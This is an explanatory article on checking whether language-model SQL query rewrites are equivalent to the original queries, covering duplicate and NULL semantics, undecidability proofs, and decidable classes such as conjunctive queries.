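# Verifying that an AI agent's optimized query still computes what the original did

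## Queries, rewrites and what it means for two queries to be equivalent

Query rewriting means replacing a slow database query with a different one that returns the same answer in less time. Database administrators have long done this by hand, and language models now do it too. *QUITE* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cut the running time of one benchmark query by a factor of 37.5, mostly by computing a repeated intermediate result once and reusing it.

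A developer who runs the original query and the model's much faster rewrite on the company's database, and gets the same rows from both, has compared them on only one state of the data. Once new customers and orders are added, the two queries may start to give different answers without any error message. Narasayya and Chaudhuri, in *Leveraging Query Optimizers to Verify the Soundness of LLM-based Query Rewrites*, point out that matching answers on the current database are necessary for a correct rewrite but not sufficient. They use the term "candidate rewrite" for a rewrite that has passed this comparison (ignoring row order) but has not yet been proved correct. About a third of the rewrites in their experiments did not pass the comparison.

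### Tables, queries and the optimizer

A relational database stores data in tables, each with a fixed set of columns and any number of rows. People and programs retrieve data by writing queries, nearly always in the language SQL. An SQL query describes which rows the user wants but not how to find them. *ReSequel* (Fathollahzadeh, Mansour and Boehm, 2026) cites this property as one of the reasons for SQL's success.

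The query optimizer, a component of the database system, determines how a query is run. For example, it selects which table to read first and whether to use an index, a lookup structure like the index of a book. According to PostgreSQL's *Planner/Optimizer* page, the system can usually execute a query in many ways that all produce the same results, and the optimizer picks the one it estimates will be fastest.

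Optimizers also rewrite queries, using rules that database engineers have written over decades. If a query matches rows of two tables on a = b and keeps only rows with b > 7, one such rule adds the condition a > 7 so that the system can discard rows of the first table early. Large systems have thousands of these rules. But the rules work by pattern matching, and Fathollahzadeh and colleagues describe how a small change in a query's wording can keep a useful rule from applying. Badly worded queries therefore often stay slow, and AI is used to rewrite them.

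An AI system can write a new query text freely, as *QUITE* does. It can also leave the text alone and add hints, which *Training-Free Query Optimization via LLM-Based Plan Similarity* (2025) describes as directives that steer the optimizer towards, for example, a particular index. Or it can choose which known rewrite rules to apply and in what order, as in *LLM-R2* (2024). A hint changes only how the database computes the answer, and a known rule has its own justification. Free rewriting has neither safeguard, so it accounts for most of the difficulty in verifying equivalence.

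### One query and three attempts to speed it up

Take a small shop with two tables.

```
customers (id, name):             (1, Ann)  (2, Ann)  (3, Bo)
orders    (order_id, customer_id): (10, 1)   (11, 1)   (12, 2)
```

Two customers are named Ann. The first has placed two orders, the second has placed one, and Bo has placed none.

The shop's schema, the description of its tables, also contains integrity constraints, which are rules the data must obey. The column `id` is the primary key of `customers`, so every row has a value there and no two rows share one. The column `customer_id` is a foreign key, so a customer number in `orders` must exist in `customers`. If someone tries to store a row that breaks a constraint, the system raises an error, as PostgreSQL's *Constraints* page explains.

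The shop wants the names of all customers who have ordered something:

```
SELECT name FROM customers
WHERE id IN (SELECT customer_id FROM orders)
```

The part in parentheses returns the customer numbers in the orders table: 1, 1, 2. The outer part keeps each customer whose `id` is in that list. That keeps customers 1 and 2, both named Ann, so the result is Ann, Ann. The repetition matters here because the two Anns are different people.

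Now suppose an AI proposes these three rewrites:

```
A:  SELECT name FROM customers
    JOIN orders ON customer_id = id

B:  SELECT DISTINCT name FROM customers
    JOIN orders ON customer_id = id

C:  SELECT name FROM customers
    JOIN (SELECT DISTINCT customer_id FROM orders) AS buyers
    ON customer_id = id
```

A join pairs each row of one table with every row of the other that meets the join condition. In rewrite A, customer 1 pairs with orders 10 and 11, and customer 2 pairs with order 12, so the query returns the name Ann three times. The manual for the MySQL database system describes the same effect in a plain join of classes with enrolled students, which lists each class once for every student enrolled in it.

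Rewrite B is an attempt to fix this with `DISTINCT`, which removes repeated rows from the result. That works in the manual's example because the query returns class numbers, and no two classes share a number. But customers can share a name, so `DISTINCT` merges the two Anns into one row and the shop's list is missing a customer. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) opens with almost the same pair of queries, one returning each VIP customer's name once and the other returning it once per distinct customer. They agree on every single-row table and differ only when two VIP customers share a name.

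Rewrite C removes the repeats from the list of customer numbers before the join. It returns Ann, Ann, which is correct, and it is also correct on any other data, with or without the constraints. For each row of `customers`, the original query returns the name once if at least one order carries that customer's number, and otherwise not at all. In C the list of buyers contains each number at most once, so the join also returns the name once under the same condition.

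A test could easily have missed the fault in A. If order 11 did not exist, every customer would have at most one order, and A would return Ann, Ann, just as the original does. B would fail on that data, but it would pass on any data where no two buyers share a name. Both queries might pass on data from a new shop with few customers and no repeat buyers.

A would always return the right answer if the schema declared `customer_id` in `orders` to be unique, so that each customer could have only one order. The system would then refuse to store order 11, and no customer could pair with two orders. Ke, Li and Li (2026), in *Logos*, discuss a real case from Discourse, an application whose database has a table of users and a table recording which user belongs to which group. The original query picks the active users whose `id` is `IN` the list of members of group 8861, and the rewrite uses a plain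 join, as A does. The rewrite is correct because the schema allows only one membership row per group and user.

Deciding whether a rewrite is safe sometimes requires knowing the database's integrity constraints as well as the text of the two queries. He, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *VeriEQL*, collected 24,455 pairs of queries, most of them from the programming-exercise site LeetCode, and more than 95% came with such constraints.

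### Equivalence, and three meanings of "the same answer"

Two queries are equivalent if they return the same answer on every database that fits the schema and satisfies its declared constraints. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* calls such a database "legal". In symbols, Q₁ and Q₂ are equivalent if Q₁(D) = Q₂(D) for every legal database D, where Q(D) is the answer that query Q returns on D. There is no upper limit on the number of rows in D.

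Declaring another constraint makes some databases illegal, so the queries have to agree on fewer databases. This can make a wrong rewrite correct, as it did with A, but it can never do the reverse.

The equals sign in this definition still needs a meaning, because there are three reasonable ways to compare two answers.

| Query | Answer | As a set | As a bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, Ann | {Ann} | Ann twice |
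| Rewrite A | Ann, Ann, Ann | {Ann} | Ann three times |
| Rewrite B | Ann | {Ann} | Ann once |
| Rewrite C | Ann, Ann | {Ann} | Ann twice |

Set semantics ignores duplicates and order. Under it, all four queries agree on any data, because each returns a name exactly when some customer with that name has an order. Anyone who compared the results as sets would accept all three rewrites.

Under bag semantics, two results are equal if each row occurs the same number of times in both, regardless of order. SQL treats the result of an ordinary query this way, and under these semantics only C is equivalent to the original.

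Duplicate rows can make a sum wrong. In *Time to Move on*, Aref, Libkin and Martens (2026) describe a customer, Jane, who places one order for $1,000 containing two electronics items, a laptop and a phone. A query that joins orders to their items and then sums the order amounts reports that Jane spent $2,000, because the join produces the order twice. This is the same mistake as in rewrite A, followed by a sum.

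Under list semantics, duplicates and row order both count. This matters when a query contains `ORDER BY`, which sorts the result. Without `ORDER BY`, according to PostgreSQL's *Sorting Rows* page, row order is unspecified, depends on the execution plan and disk layout, and should not be relied on. Rejecting a rewrite for returning unsorted rows in a different order would make no sense, so the checker that He and colleagues built compares answers as bags unless the queries sort. If one query lists the shop's buyers by ascending `id` and another by descending `id`, their answers are equal as bags but different as lists.

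The Discourse query is an awkward case in between. It ends with `LIMIT 20`, which keeps only the first 20 rows, and it has no `ORDER BY`. If 21 users qualify, any one of them may be left out, so the query has 21 different correct answers, and two runs of the same query could return different ones. Ke and colleagues handle this by treating two queries as equivalent if they have the same set of possible answers. A single run with different results therefore doesn't prove such a rewrite wrong.

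### Missing values

SQL marks a missing value with NULL. A comparison with NULL evaluates to unknown, a third truth value besides true and false. This causes some of the least intuitive differences between queries.

Suppose the shop sells something to a passer-by who leaves no name, and records the order as (13, NULL). The foreign key does not prevent this, since a row with NULL in the foreign key column normally doesn't have to match anything. The shop now wants the customers who have never ordered, and there are two natural ways to ask:

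```
SELECT name FROM customers
WHERE id NOT IN (SELECT customer_id FROM orders)

SELECT name FROM customers
WHERE NOT EXISTS (SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = id)
```

Before order 13, both queries return Bo. After it, the first returns nothing at all and the second still returns Bo.

For Bo, who is customer 3, the first query compares 3 with 1, 1, 2 and NULL. The first three comparisons are false and the last is unknown, since the missing number might be 3. It is therefore unknown whether 3 is in the list, and the negation is unknown too. `WHERE` keeps a row only if its condition is true, so Bo drops out. A single order with a NULL `customer_id` empties the result in this way, however many customers the shop has. PostgreSQL's *Subquery Expressions* page gives the full rule. In the second query, the inner part looks for orders where `customer_id = 3` is true. It finds none, so `NOT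 EXISTS` is true and Bo stays.

Aref and colleagues add a third formulation, `EXCEPT`, which subtracts one table from another. They take a table R with two rows, 1 and NULL, and a table S with one row, NULL, and compute "R without S" all three ways. `NOT IN` returns no rows, and `NOT EXISTS` returns both. `EXCEPT` returns only the 1, because set operations treat two NULLs as equal.

A constraint can again remove the difference. If the schema declares `customer_id` as `NOT NULL`, order 13 is not allowed and the shop's two queries are equivalent. Without that constraint, a correct rewrite of `NOT IN` into `NOT EXISTS` has to add explicit tests for NULL to the inner condition, as *Database Research needs an Abstract Relational Query Language* (2025) shows. The MySQL optimizer can turn a negated subquery into an antijoin, a fast operation that returns only the rows without a match, but in most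 cases it doesn't if the columns may contain NULL. A language model that writes SQL freely has no such restriction unless someone adds a check on its rewrites.

Order 13 does not change what the earlier queries return. A, B and C are unaffected because NULL matches no `id` in a join. In the original query, the condition for Bo changes from false to unknown, but `WHERE` discards the row either way.

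Constraints treat the third truth value, unknown, the opposite way. A rule that prices must be positive accepts a missing price, because an unknown condition does not count as a violation. A unique column in PostgreSQL may by default contain many NULLs, so a shop that allowed one order per customer could still record any number of orders with no customer. Rewrite A would still be equivalent to the original, since those orders never join to a customer.

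### What a checker can establish

A counterexample is a concrete legal database on which two queries give different answers. Rewrite A fails on a database with one customer who has two orders, and B fails on one with two customers who have the same name and one order each. A single counterexample proves that a rewrite is not equivalent to the original, but the database must satisfy the constraints. In the shop that allows one order per customer, the database that refutes A is illegal, so it doesn't count as a counterexample. Agreement between the queries on test databases is much weaker evidence, because there are infinitely many legal databases and no number of tests can cover them all.

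A prover is a tool that tries to show that two queries are equivalent by reasoning about them and the constraints, without running them on data. It returns "equivalent" or "unknown", and it is sound if it never returns "equivalent" for queries that are not equivalent. A result of "unknown" is not evidence against the rewrite, which may be faulty or may be correct but need a proof that the prover cannot find.

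A checker is complete if it passes every pair of equivalent queries. Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, because a tool that always returns "unknown" is sound and a tool that passes every pair is complete. No tool can be both for all of SQL, because query equivalence is undecidable in general.

A bounded checker searches all legal databases up to a fixed size, say at most N rows per table, for a counterexample. Finding one proves the rewrite wrong. If there are none, the queries agree on all databases up to that size but may still differ on larger ones. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bound to be Complete*, call such tools "complete verifiers", meaning that a pair which fails the check is guaranteed to be non-equivalent, though a pass does not prove equivalence.

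With a bound of one row per table, the shop has at most one customer and one order, and A, B and C all match the original. With a bound of two, the checker finds counterexamples to A and to B, while C passes. C would also pass with any larger bound, but proving this requires the argument about the list of buyers.

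## Why no procedure can decide equivalence for all of SQL

A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance of it correctly in finite time. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops, is undecidable. Query equivalence is also undecidable, because an algorithm can turn any program into a pair of SQL queries that are equivalent exactly when the program runs forever. A checker that decided equivalence for every pair of queries would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist. This limit applies to AI as well, since a language model and the code around it together form an algorithm.

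A different argument, based on counting rows, also shows that no procedure can decide equivalence for all of SQL. It uses other features of SQL, so dropping just one feature from the language would not make equivalence decidable.

### A table that records a program's run

First-order logic is the language of statements built from "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". "For every order there exists a customer with that number" is a first-order sentence about the shop's tables. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide whether any given first-order sentence is true in at least one finite structure, which for a database is a set of finite tables.

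Applying this to queries requires a result by Edgar Codd. Relational algebra is the small set of table operations at the core of SQL: selecting rows, selecting columns, joining, union and difference. Codd showed that relational algebra expresses the same queries as first-order formulas, as long as the answer depends only on values in the database. (The formula "every number that is not in `orders`" fails this condition, since infinitely many numbers qualify.) *Codd's Theorem for Databases over Semirings* (2025) extends the result to tables whose rows carry labels, such as the number of copies of each row.

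*Trakhtenbrot's Theorem* (Lanzinger, 2024) explains that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary query returns anything on at least one database. An optimizer with such an algorithm could replace every query that never returns a row with an empty result, without running it. Lanzinger concludes that the theorem "rules out perfect query optimization".

The proof uses tables to store the computation of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can run any program. The machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that is positioned at one cell. The machine is always in one of finitely many states. For each combination of state and symbol under the head, a rule determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next.

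Suppose a machine in state A on a blank cell writes 1, moves right and goes into state B. In state B on a blank cell it writes 1, moves left and halts. Starting on a blank tape, it takes two steps, and a table `run` can record them:

| time | cell | symbol | state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | blank | A |
| 0 | 1 | blank | - |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | - |
| 1 | 1 | blank | B |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | halt |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | - |

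The last column holds the machine's state in the row where the head stands, and a dash elsewhere. An SQL query can look for errors in this record. This one checks part of the rule for state A:

```
SELECT * FROM run AS r
WHERE r.state = 'A' AND r.symbol = 'blank'
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT * FROM run AS s
    WHERE s.time = r.time + 1
      AND s.cell = r.cell + 1
      AND s.state = 'B')
```

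It returns each row after which the machine should have moved right into state B but, according to the table, did not. It returns nothing on the table above. Similar queries find a wrongly written symbol, a cell that changes while the head is elsewhere, two heads at the same time, a cell that has rows for only some times, or a wrong starting position. A primary key on `time` and `cell` ensures that each cell holds only one symbol at a time.

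The complete query, H, returns a row if `run` contains a halting state and none of the error queries returns a row. A short program can write H for any machine from that machine's list of rules.

The query `SELECT 1 WHERE 1 = 0` returns nothing on any database. If the machine halts, the record of its run is a database on which H returns a row, so the two queries are not equivalent. If the machine never halts, every step needs another one after it, and no finite table can hold them all. H is then empty on every database, and the queries are equivalent. A procedure that could decide this equivalence could therefore decide whether the machine halts.

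The argument depends on tables being finite. Lanzinger's version requires only that the times be ordered, not that they be integers. So an infinite table could list every step of a machine that never halts, then add one more time, later than all the others, at which the machine has supposedly halted.

According to *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq* (2021), one table with two columns and no constraints is enough for undecidability. The paper proves the theorem in Coq, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. If all tables have a single column, the logical problem is decidable.

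The encoding also shows that the smallest counterexample can be very large. A machine with a little over 50 states can write fifty 1s on its tape and then count down from that binary number to zero. This takes more than 10¹⁵ steps, so the smallest database that separates H from the empty query has more than 10¹⁵ rows, although H itself fits on a few pages. *Finite Model Theory* (2025), a set of University of Washington lecture slides, gives the general result that no computable function of a sentence's length limits the size of the smallest structure that makes it true. If there were one, an algorithm could try every structure up to that size and then stop with a definite answer. There is therefore no general formula for how far a bounded checker must search before a pass counts as a proof.

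### Queries that compute polynomials

If table X has x rows and table Y has y rows, their cross join, which pairs every row of one with every row of the other, has xy rows. `UNION ALL` puts two results together and keeps all duplicates, so their row counts add up. With multiplication and addition, queries can compute polynomials:

```
P:  SELECT 1 FROM X CROSS JOIN Y
    UNION ALL
    SELECT 1 FROM X CROSS JOIN Y

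Q:  SELECT 1 FROM X AS a CROSS JOIN X AS b
    UNION ALL
    SELECT 1 FROM Y AS a CROSS JOIN Y AS b
```

Both queries return copies of the same row, the number 1. P returns 2xy copies and Q returns x² + y² copies.

`EXCEPT ALL` subtracts copies of rows. If a row occurs m times in the first result and n times in the second, m − n copies remain, or none if n is larger. *Verifying SQL Queries using Theories of Tables and Relations* (Mohamed, Reynolds and colleagues, 2024) builds this rule into a solver for SQL. With three rows in X and two in Y, P returns 12 copies and Q returns 13, so `P EXCEPT ALL Q` is empty. It is empty on every other database too, because Q's count minus P's is x² + y² − 2xy = (x − y)², which is never negative. In general, `P EXCEPT ALL Q` is equivalent to the empty query exactly when the polynomial of P never exceeds the polynomial of Q.

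No algorithm can decide this for all polynomials, because Hilbert's tenth problem is unsolvable. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure that determines whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such procedure exists, even if only nonnegative solutions count.

Ioannidis and Ramakrishnan (1995), in *Containment of Conjunctive Queries*, turned equations into queries. They proved that containment is undecidable for unions of simple join queries when duplicates count. Containment here means that each row occurs in the second answer at least as often as in the first. The steps are as follows, for an equation A = 0:

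1. The equation has no solution exactly when A is never 0. Since A takes only integer values, that is the same as A² being at least 1 everywhere.
2. Multiply out A² and move every term with a minus sign to the other side of the inequality 1 ≤ A². Both sides are now polynomials with positive coefficients.
3. Write each side as a query. A term such as 3x²y becomes three identical branches of a `UNION ALL`, each multiplying X by X by Y.

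Take the equation 2x = 2y + 1, which has no solution because an even number is never odd. Here A = 2x − 2y − 1, and after squaring, rearranging and dividing by 4 the inequality is

2xy + x ≤ x² + y² + y.

These are the queries P and Q from above, with a branch reading X added to P and a branch reading Y added to Q. The inequality holds for all integers but fails for x = ½ and y = 0, so a checker that allows row counts to be fractions could not prove it. A proof is still easy in this case, but for other equations, finding one can be as hard as any problem in number theory.

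In the 1995 proof, a variable stands for the number of copies of one row. *Bag Semantics Query Containment* (Marcinkowski and Ostropolski-Nalewaja, 2025) instead uses the number of rows in a table without duplicates, as in the example here. The problem is therefore undecidable even when every table has a primary key.

This argument depends on `EXCEPT ALL`, which turns a question about containment into one about equivalence. For unions of simple join queries with duplicates counted, equivalence is decidable but containment is not, according to the known results listed in *Containment of Conjunctive Queries with Negative Information over Semirings* (Badia, Noguera and colleagues, 2026). The polynomials make this difference plausible. Two polynomials agree everywhere only if they have the same coefficients, which is easy to check, but there is no general test for whether one always stays below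 the other.

With SQL's `COUNT` function, the queries can be very short:

```
SELECT 1
FROM (SELECT COUNT(*) AS m FROM X) AS a
CROSS JOIN (SELECT COUNT(*) AS n FROM Y) AS b
WHERE m * m = 61 * (n + 1) * (n + 1) + 1
```

The equation's smallest solution is m = 1,766,319,049 and n = 226,153,979, so the query is empty on every database where X has fewer than about 1.77 billion rows. It is not equivalent to the empty query, but someone who tried it on thousands of databases would probably conclude that it never returns anything.

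If the condition is instead (m + 1)³ + (n + 1)³ = (k + 1)³, where k is the size of a third table, the query never returns a row, by Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes. We can't tell from the form of the two queries which of them can return a row.

### Refuting is easier than proving

Given enough time, a program can confirm that two queries are not equivalent. It goes through all finite databases in order of storage size, skips those that break a constraint, and runs both queries on the rest, so it eventually reaches a counterexample if one exists. Rewrite A from the shop would fail early, on a database with one customer and two orders. If the queries are equivalent, however, the search goes on forever, and an observer can never tell that it will find nothing.

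No proof system can prove every true equivalence without also proving some false ones. The University of Washington slides give a short argument for this, stated for logical sentences. If such a system existed, one program could list all its proofs while another searched for a counterexample. For any pair of queries, one of the two programs would eventually succeed, so together they would decide equivalence, which is impossible. *The umbilical cord of finite model theory* (2023) states that there is "no reasonable deductive system for finite validity". Every sound prover therefore misses some equivalent pairs, and adding a new rule lets it prove more of them but never all.

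The situation is reversed in ordinary logic, which also allows infinite structures. Kurt Gödel proved that every sentence true in all structures has a proof. A sentence that isn't true in all of them may have only infinite counterexamples, which no search can go through.

This matters for provers that use ordinary first-order logic, because their proofs must also hold for infinite tables. For example, a table `rota (id, next)` might record the one colleague each employee hands over to. `id` is the primary key, and `next` is unique, never NULL, and always matches an existing `id`. Which employees does nobody hand over to?

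```
SELECT id FROM rota
WHERE id NOT IN (SELECT next FROM rota)
```

If there are ten employees, `next` contains ten different values, all of them employees, so every employee occurs there. The same holds for any finite number of employees, so the query's result is always empty. But in an infinite table where employee 1 hands over to 2, 2 to 3 and so on, nobody hands over to 1, so the result isn't empty. A prover restricted to ordinary first-order logic therefore can't show that the result is empty for every finite table, although a short counting argument proves it.

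The problem is worse for general programs, where no procedure can reliably confirm even non-equivalence. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide any property of what programs compute, unless all programs have that property or none do. A University of Washington database course (2012) compares the undecidability of analysing relational queries to this theorem. But a query without recursion always finishes on a finite database, so the answers of two such queries can always be compared. A program may never finish on some input, and then waiting for its output does not settle whether it differs from another program's.

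### What undecidability rules out

The theorems rule out a checker that gives the right answer for every pair of queries, but a particular pair can still be proved equivalent. The proof for rewrite C in the shop example took only a few sentences, and many useful rewrites have similarly short proofs.

An optimizing agent does not control the original query, but it chooses the rewrite. Its developers can therefore instruct it to propose only rewrites that a given prover can certify, or to supply a proof with each rewrite. Checking a finished proof always terminates, even though the search for one may not. Under this policy, some correct, faster rewrites go unused because nobody has a proof that they are equivalent to the original.

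Verification is still possible for some classes of queries, even though equivalence is undecidable for SQL as a whole. *Attacking Diophantus* (Konstantinidis, Li and Mogavero, 2026) reverses the direction of Ioannidis and Ramakrishnan's encoding. It translates containment for one class of join queries into polynomial inequalities, and proves that an algorithm can solve all the inequalities that arise in this way. A decidable problem can still be slow to solve, however. The upper limit the paper proves for the running time is doubly exponential, meaning that the size of the query appears in the exponent of an exponent.

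Real tools often fail because of engineering limits rather than undecidability. Ding and colleagues tested their bounded checker on 997 pairs of queries derived from Spider, a benchmark for AI systems that write SQL. It handled all of them, up to its size bound, and found counterexamples for 271. The best earlier tool of this kind supported only 716. Better engineering removed the limits that had excluded the other 281.

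A real database has to fit on a finite disk, so there are only finitely many cases to check, but there are far too many to check them all. A table with ten rows and a single column of 32-bit integers already has about 6 × 10⁸⁹ possible contents. Some people dismiss undecidability as irrelevant in practice, but the finite size of real databases doesn't justify doing so.

The encodings in this section use `NOT EXISTS`, `UNION ALL`, `COUNT` and joins of a table with itself, all of which occur in everyday business queries. A tool can't exclude the difficult cases by rejecting these features without also rejecting much of the SQL that people want to speed up. Nobody writes queries that simulate Turing machines, though, and some of the proofs do rely on absurd queries. Marcinkowski and Ostropolski-Nalewaja recall a 2006 proof that containment is undecidable for single join queries with "not equal"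 conditions. It needs queries with at least 59¹⁰ such conditions, or about 5 × 10¹⁷, far more than anyone could write down. But a 2024 proof needs only one such condition in each query.

In practice, undecidability mainly affects how people should build and use checkers. A vendor who advertises a tool that always reaches the correct verdict on any two SQL queries is wrong, whatever technology the tool uses. A sound prover needs a time limit, and whoever runs a rewriting agent must decide beforehand what to do with rewrites that come back as "unknown". Keeping the original query is always safe because it returns the right answer, though more slowly.

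## Kinds of queries for which equivalence can be decided

Conjunctive queries use only joins, equality conditions and a choice of output columns. In SQL, they are `SELECT ... FROM ... WHERE` blocks whose conditions are all equalities connected by `AND`. Chaudhuri and Vardi note in *Optimization of Real Conjunctive Queries* (1993) that many of the queries people run have this form. In 1977, Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin found an algorithm that decides whether any two conjunctive queries are equivalent under set semantics, which ignores duplicate rows. Most later results on decidable kinds of queries extend their method.

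### The homomorphism test

Database theorists write conjunctive queries in a short notation. For a table E with two columns, take these two:

```
Q1(x) :- E(x, y), E(x, z)
Q2(x) :- E(x, y)
```

The left side gives the output columns. The right side lists atoms, each standing for one row that must exist, and columns that share a variable must have equal values. Q1 joins E with itself on the first column and returns that column. Q2 returns the first column of E.

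The following steps determine whether every answer of Q2 is also an answer of Q1:

1. Freeze Q2, which means treating its variables as ordinary values and its atoms as rows. This gives a tiny database in which E has the single row (x, y).
2. Run Q1 on this database.
3. Look for the frozen output of Q2, here the value x, in the result. If it is there, the containment holds on every database. If not, the tiny database is a counterexample.

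Q1 returns x because both of its atoms can match the one row. This match maps x to x and both y and z to y. It is a homomorphism, which is a mapping from one query's variables to the other's that turns every atom into an atom of the other query and leaves output columns and constants unchanged. In the opposite direction, frozen Q1 has the rows (x, y) and (x, z), and Q2 returns x on them. The two queries are therefore equivalent under set semantics.

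Checking one database is enough because homomorphisms can be chained. Suppose Q2 returns a row on some other database by matching its variables to values there. Applying the homomorphism from Q1 to Q2 and then this match gives a match for Q1 with the same output, so Q1 returns the row too.

Containment can fail, as it does for Q2 and Q3(x) :- E(x, y), E(y, z), which returns each x that starts a two-step path. Q3 returns nothing on frozen Q2 because no row starts with y, so this one-row table is a counterexample showing that Q2 is not contained in Q3. For conjunctive queries under set semantics, if any counterexample exists, there is one with no more rows than the frozen query has atoms. For full SQL, there is no computable limit on the number of rows required. According to *Homomorphism Problems in Graph Databases and Automatic Structures* (2025), containment of conjunctive queries is the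 same relation over finite databases as over all structures, so allowing infinite tables does not change the result.

An optimizer can also use the test to shorten a query by dropping an atom, checking that the shorter query is still equivalent, and repeating. Chandra and Merlin proved that every conjunctive query has a smallest equivalent version, which is unique apart from variable names. Q2 is the smallest equivalent version of Q1.

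### How long the test takes

Finding a homomorphism is an NP-complete problem. A computer can check a proposed mapping quickly, but unless P = NP, no algorithm finds one in polynomial time in every case. The problem is hard because it includes colouring a graph with three colours. Suppose one query has an atom for each edge of the graph, and freezing the other gives six rows, one for each ordered pair of different colours. A homomorphism from the first query to the second is then a way to colour the graph so that neighbouring nodes differ.

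Chaudhuri and Vardi call the NP-completeness result "somewhat misleading", because the difficulty grows with the size of the queries, not the size of the database. An atom can only map to an atom of the same table, so if two queries each join twelve tables and use each table once, there is at most one candidate mapping to check. If a table occurs five times in both queries, there are at most 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to map its atoms, and a program can discard most of them early.

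Acyclic queries are easy to check at any size. A query is acyclic if its atoms can be arranged in a tree so that, for each variable, the atoms containing it form a connected part of the tree. A chain from order items to orders to customers is acyclic, while the triangle E(x, y), E(y, z), E(z, x) is not. To run an acyclic query on the frozen database, a program can start at the leaves of the tree and work toward the root, deleting every row that has no partner in a table below it. If any row is left at the root, a match exists. Each step compares only two tables, so the program never has to revise a choice. This is the core of the Yannakakis algorithm of 1981, which Koutris, Vansummeren and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Acyclic Joins*, describe as applicable to a wide class of practical queries. Chen and Green (2011), in *Bag Equivalence of Bounded Symmetry-Degree Conjunctive Queries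 with Inequalities*, point to a more general result by Georg Gottlob and others, which shows that set containment is tractable for queries that are close to acyclic.

### Unions, comparisons and negation

A union combines the results of several conjunctive queries. Yehoshua Sagiv and Mihalis Yannakakis showed that, under set semantics, a conjunctive query is contained in a union only if a single branch of the union contains it. When the union runs on the frozen query, the required row has to come from some branch, so that branch contains the query. A checker can therefore compare two unions by testing their branches in pairs. The problem is still NP-complete, according to Badia and colleagues.

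With order comparisons such as `<`, one frozen database is no longer enough. Consider two queries that only check whether a match exists:

```
Q4() :- R(u, v), R(v, u)
Q5() :- R(x, y), x <= y
```

Q5 has a match whenever Q4 does, because either u ≤ v or v ≤ u. But the row Q5 uses depends on the values, so no single homomorphism proves this. A checker has to consider every ordering of the frozen values, including ties, and find a homomorphism for each. Three values have 13 such orderings, and ten values have about 102 million.

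Chen and Green credit Anthony Klug and Ron van der Meyden with showing that the problem is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Π₂ᵖ is one level above NP and covers problems of the form "for every ordering there is a mapping". Containment with "not equal" conditions has the same complexity. (Aref and colleagues place it in NP, but Badia and colleagues cite proofs of both the upper and the lower bound for Π₂ᵖ.) Chen and Green's analysis assumes that another value always lies between any two. This is not true of integers, so `a > 7 AND a < 9` means the same as `a = 8` in an integer column.

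Negation also requires a checker to consider separate cases. Suppose the shop records which customer referred which, and has a one-column table of VIP customers. A VIP customer x referred y, and y referred z, who is not a VIP. Then some VIP must have referred a non-VIP, because if y is a VIP, y referred z, and if y is not, x referred y. A checker can prove this by trying both possibilities for y, but not with one mapping.

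In general, the checker must consider rows that the query neither requires nor forbids. With n values, a table of k columns has nᵏ possible rows, and each may be present or absent. Badia and colleagues list the problem as Π₂ᵖ-complete if the number of columns has a fixed limit of at least two. Without a limit, it is complete for coNEXP, a class of problems that can take exponential time even if the computer guesses correctly.

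These results cover only negated atoms, each of which states that one particular row is missing and takes all of that row's values from the rest of the query. They don't cover the shop's query for customers who have never ordered, because it requires that no order have that customer number, whatever its order number, and the rest of the query doesn't supply an order number.

### Keys, foreign keys and the chase

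Integrity constraints can make more queries equivalent. The chase accounts for these constraints by applying them to each query until they have no further effect, and the homomorphism test then compares the results. *Equivalence of SQL Queries In Presence of Embedded Dependencies* (Chirkova and Genesereth, 2008) defines two kinds of chase step: applying a key makes two variables equal, and applying a foreign key adds an atom.

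This query joins the shop's `customers` table with itself:

```
SELECT a.name FROM customers AS a
JOIN customers AS b ON a.id = b.id
WHERE b.name = 'Bo'
```

A proposed rewrite is `SELECT name FROM customers WHERE name = 'Bo'`. In the short notation, the two are:

```
Original(n)   :- customers(i, n), customers(i, 'Bo')
Rewrite('Bo') :- customers(i, 'Bo')
```

The key on `id` means that if `customers` contains (i, n) and (i, m), then n = m. The original's two atoms fit this rule, with 'Bo' in place of m, so the chase step replaces n with 'Bo' throughout the query. The two atoms are now identical, and dropping one leaves exactly the rewrite. Without the key, the table could contain both (1, Ann) and (1, Bo), and the original would return Ann as well as Bo.

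The foreign key requires every row orders(o, c) to have a matching row customers(c, n). A chase step can therefore turn `Q(o) :- orders(o, c)` into `Q(o) :- orders(o, c), customers(c, n)`. The reverse rewrite removes the join, so a query that lists order numbers and joins `customers` without otherwise using its columns can skip that table. But the theory assumes that no values are missing. In SQL, the anonymous order (13, NULL) satisfies the foreign key but has no matching row in `customers`, so the join drops it. Removing the join is safe only if `customer_id` is also declared `NOT NULL`.

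The chase does not always stop. If every employee has a manager who is also an employee, one step adds a row for the manager, the next adds a row for the manager's manager, and so on. Chirkova and Genesereth prove their equivalence tests correct for all inputs on which the chase under set semantics stops.

### When duplicates count

Ordinary SQL queries return bags, and under bag semantics Q1 and Q2 are no longer equivalent. Let E contain the rows (a, b) and (a, c). Q2 returns a twice, once per row. In Q1, y and z can each independently be b or c, so Q1 returns a four times.

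Chaudhuri and Vardi proved that two conjunctive queries are equivalent under bag semantics exactly when they are isomorphic, meaning identical apart from the names of variables and the order of atoms. A row appears in the result once for each way of matching the query's atoms to stored rows, counting duplicate stored rows separately. An extra atom changes the number of copies on some database, even if it excludes no rows. If tables cannot store duplicate rows, for example because each has a primary key, a checker first removes repeated atoms and then tests for isomorphism.

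Deciding bag equivalence is exactly as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of whether two networks have the same shape. In 2015, László Babai announced an algorithm for graph isomorphism whose running time is only slightly worse than polynomial. Queries of ordinary size are easy to check.

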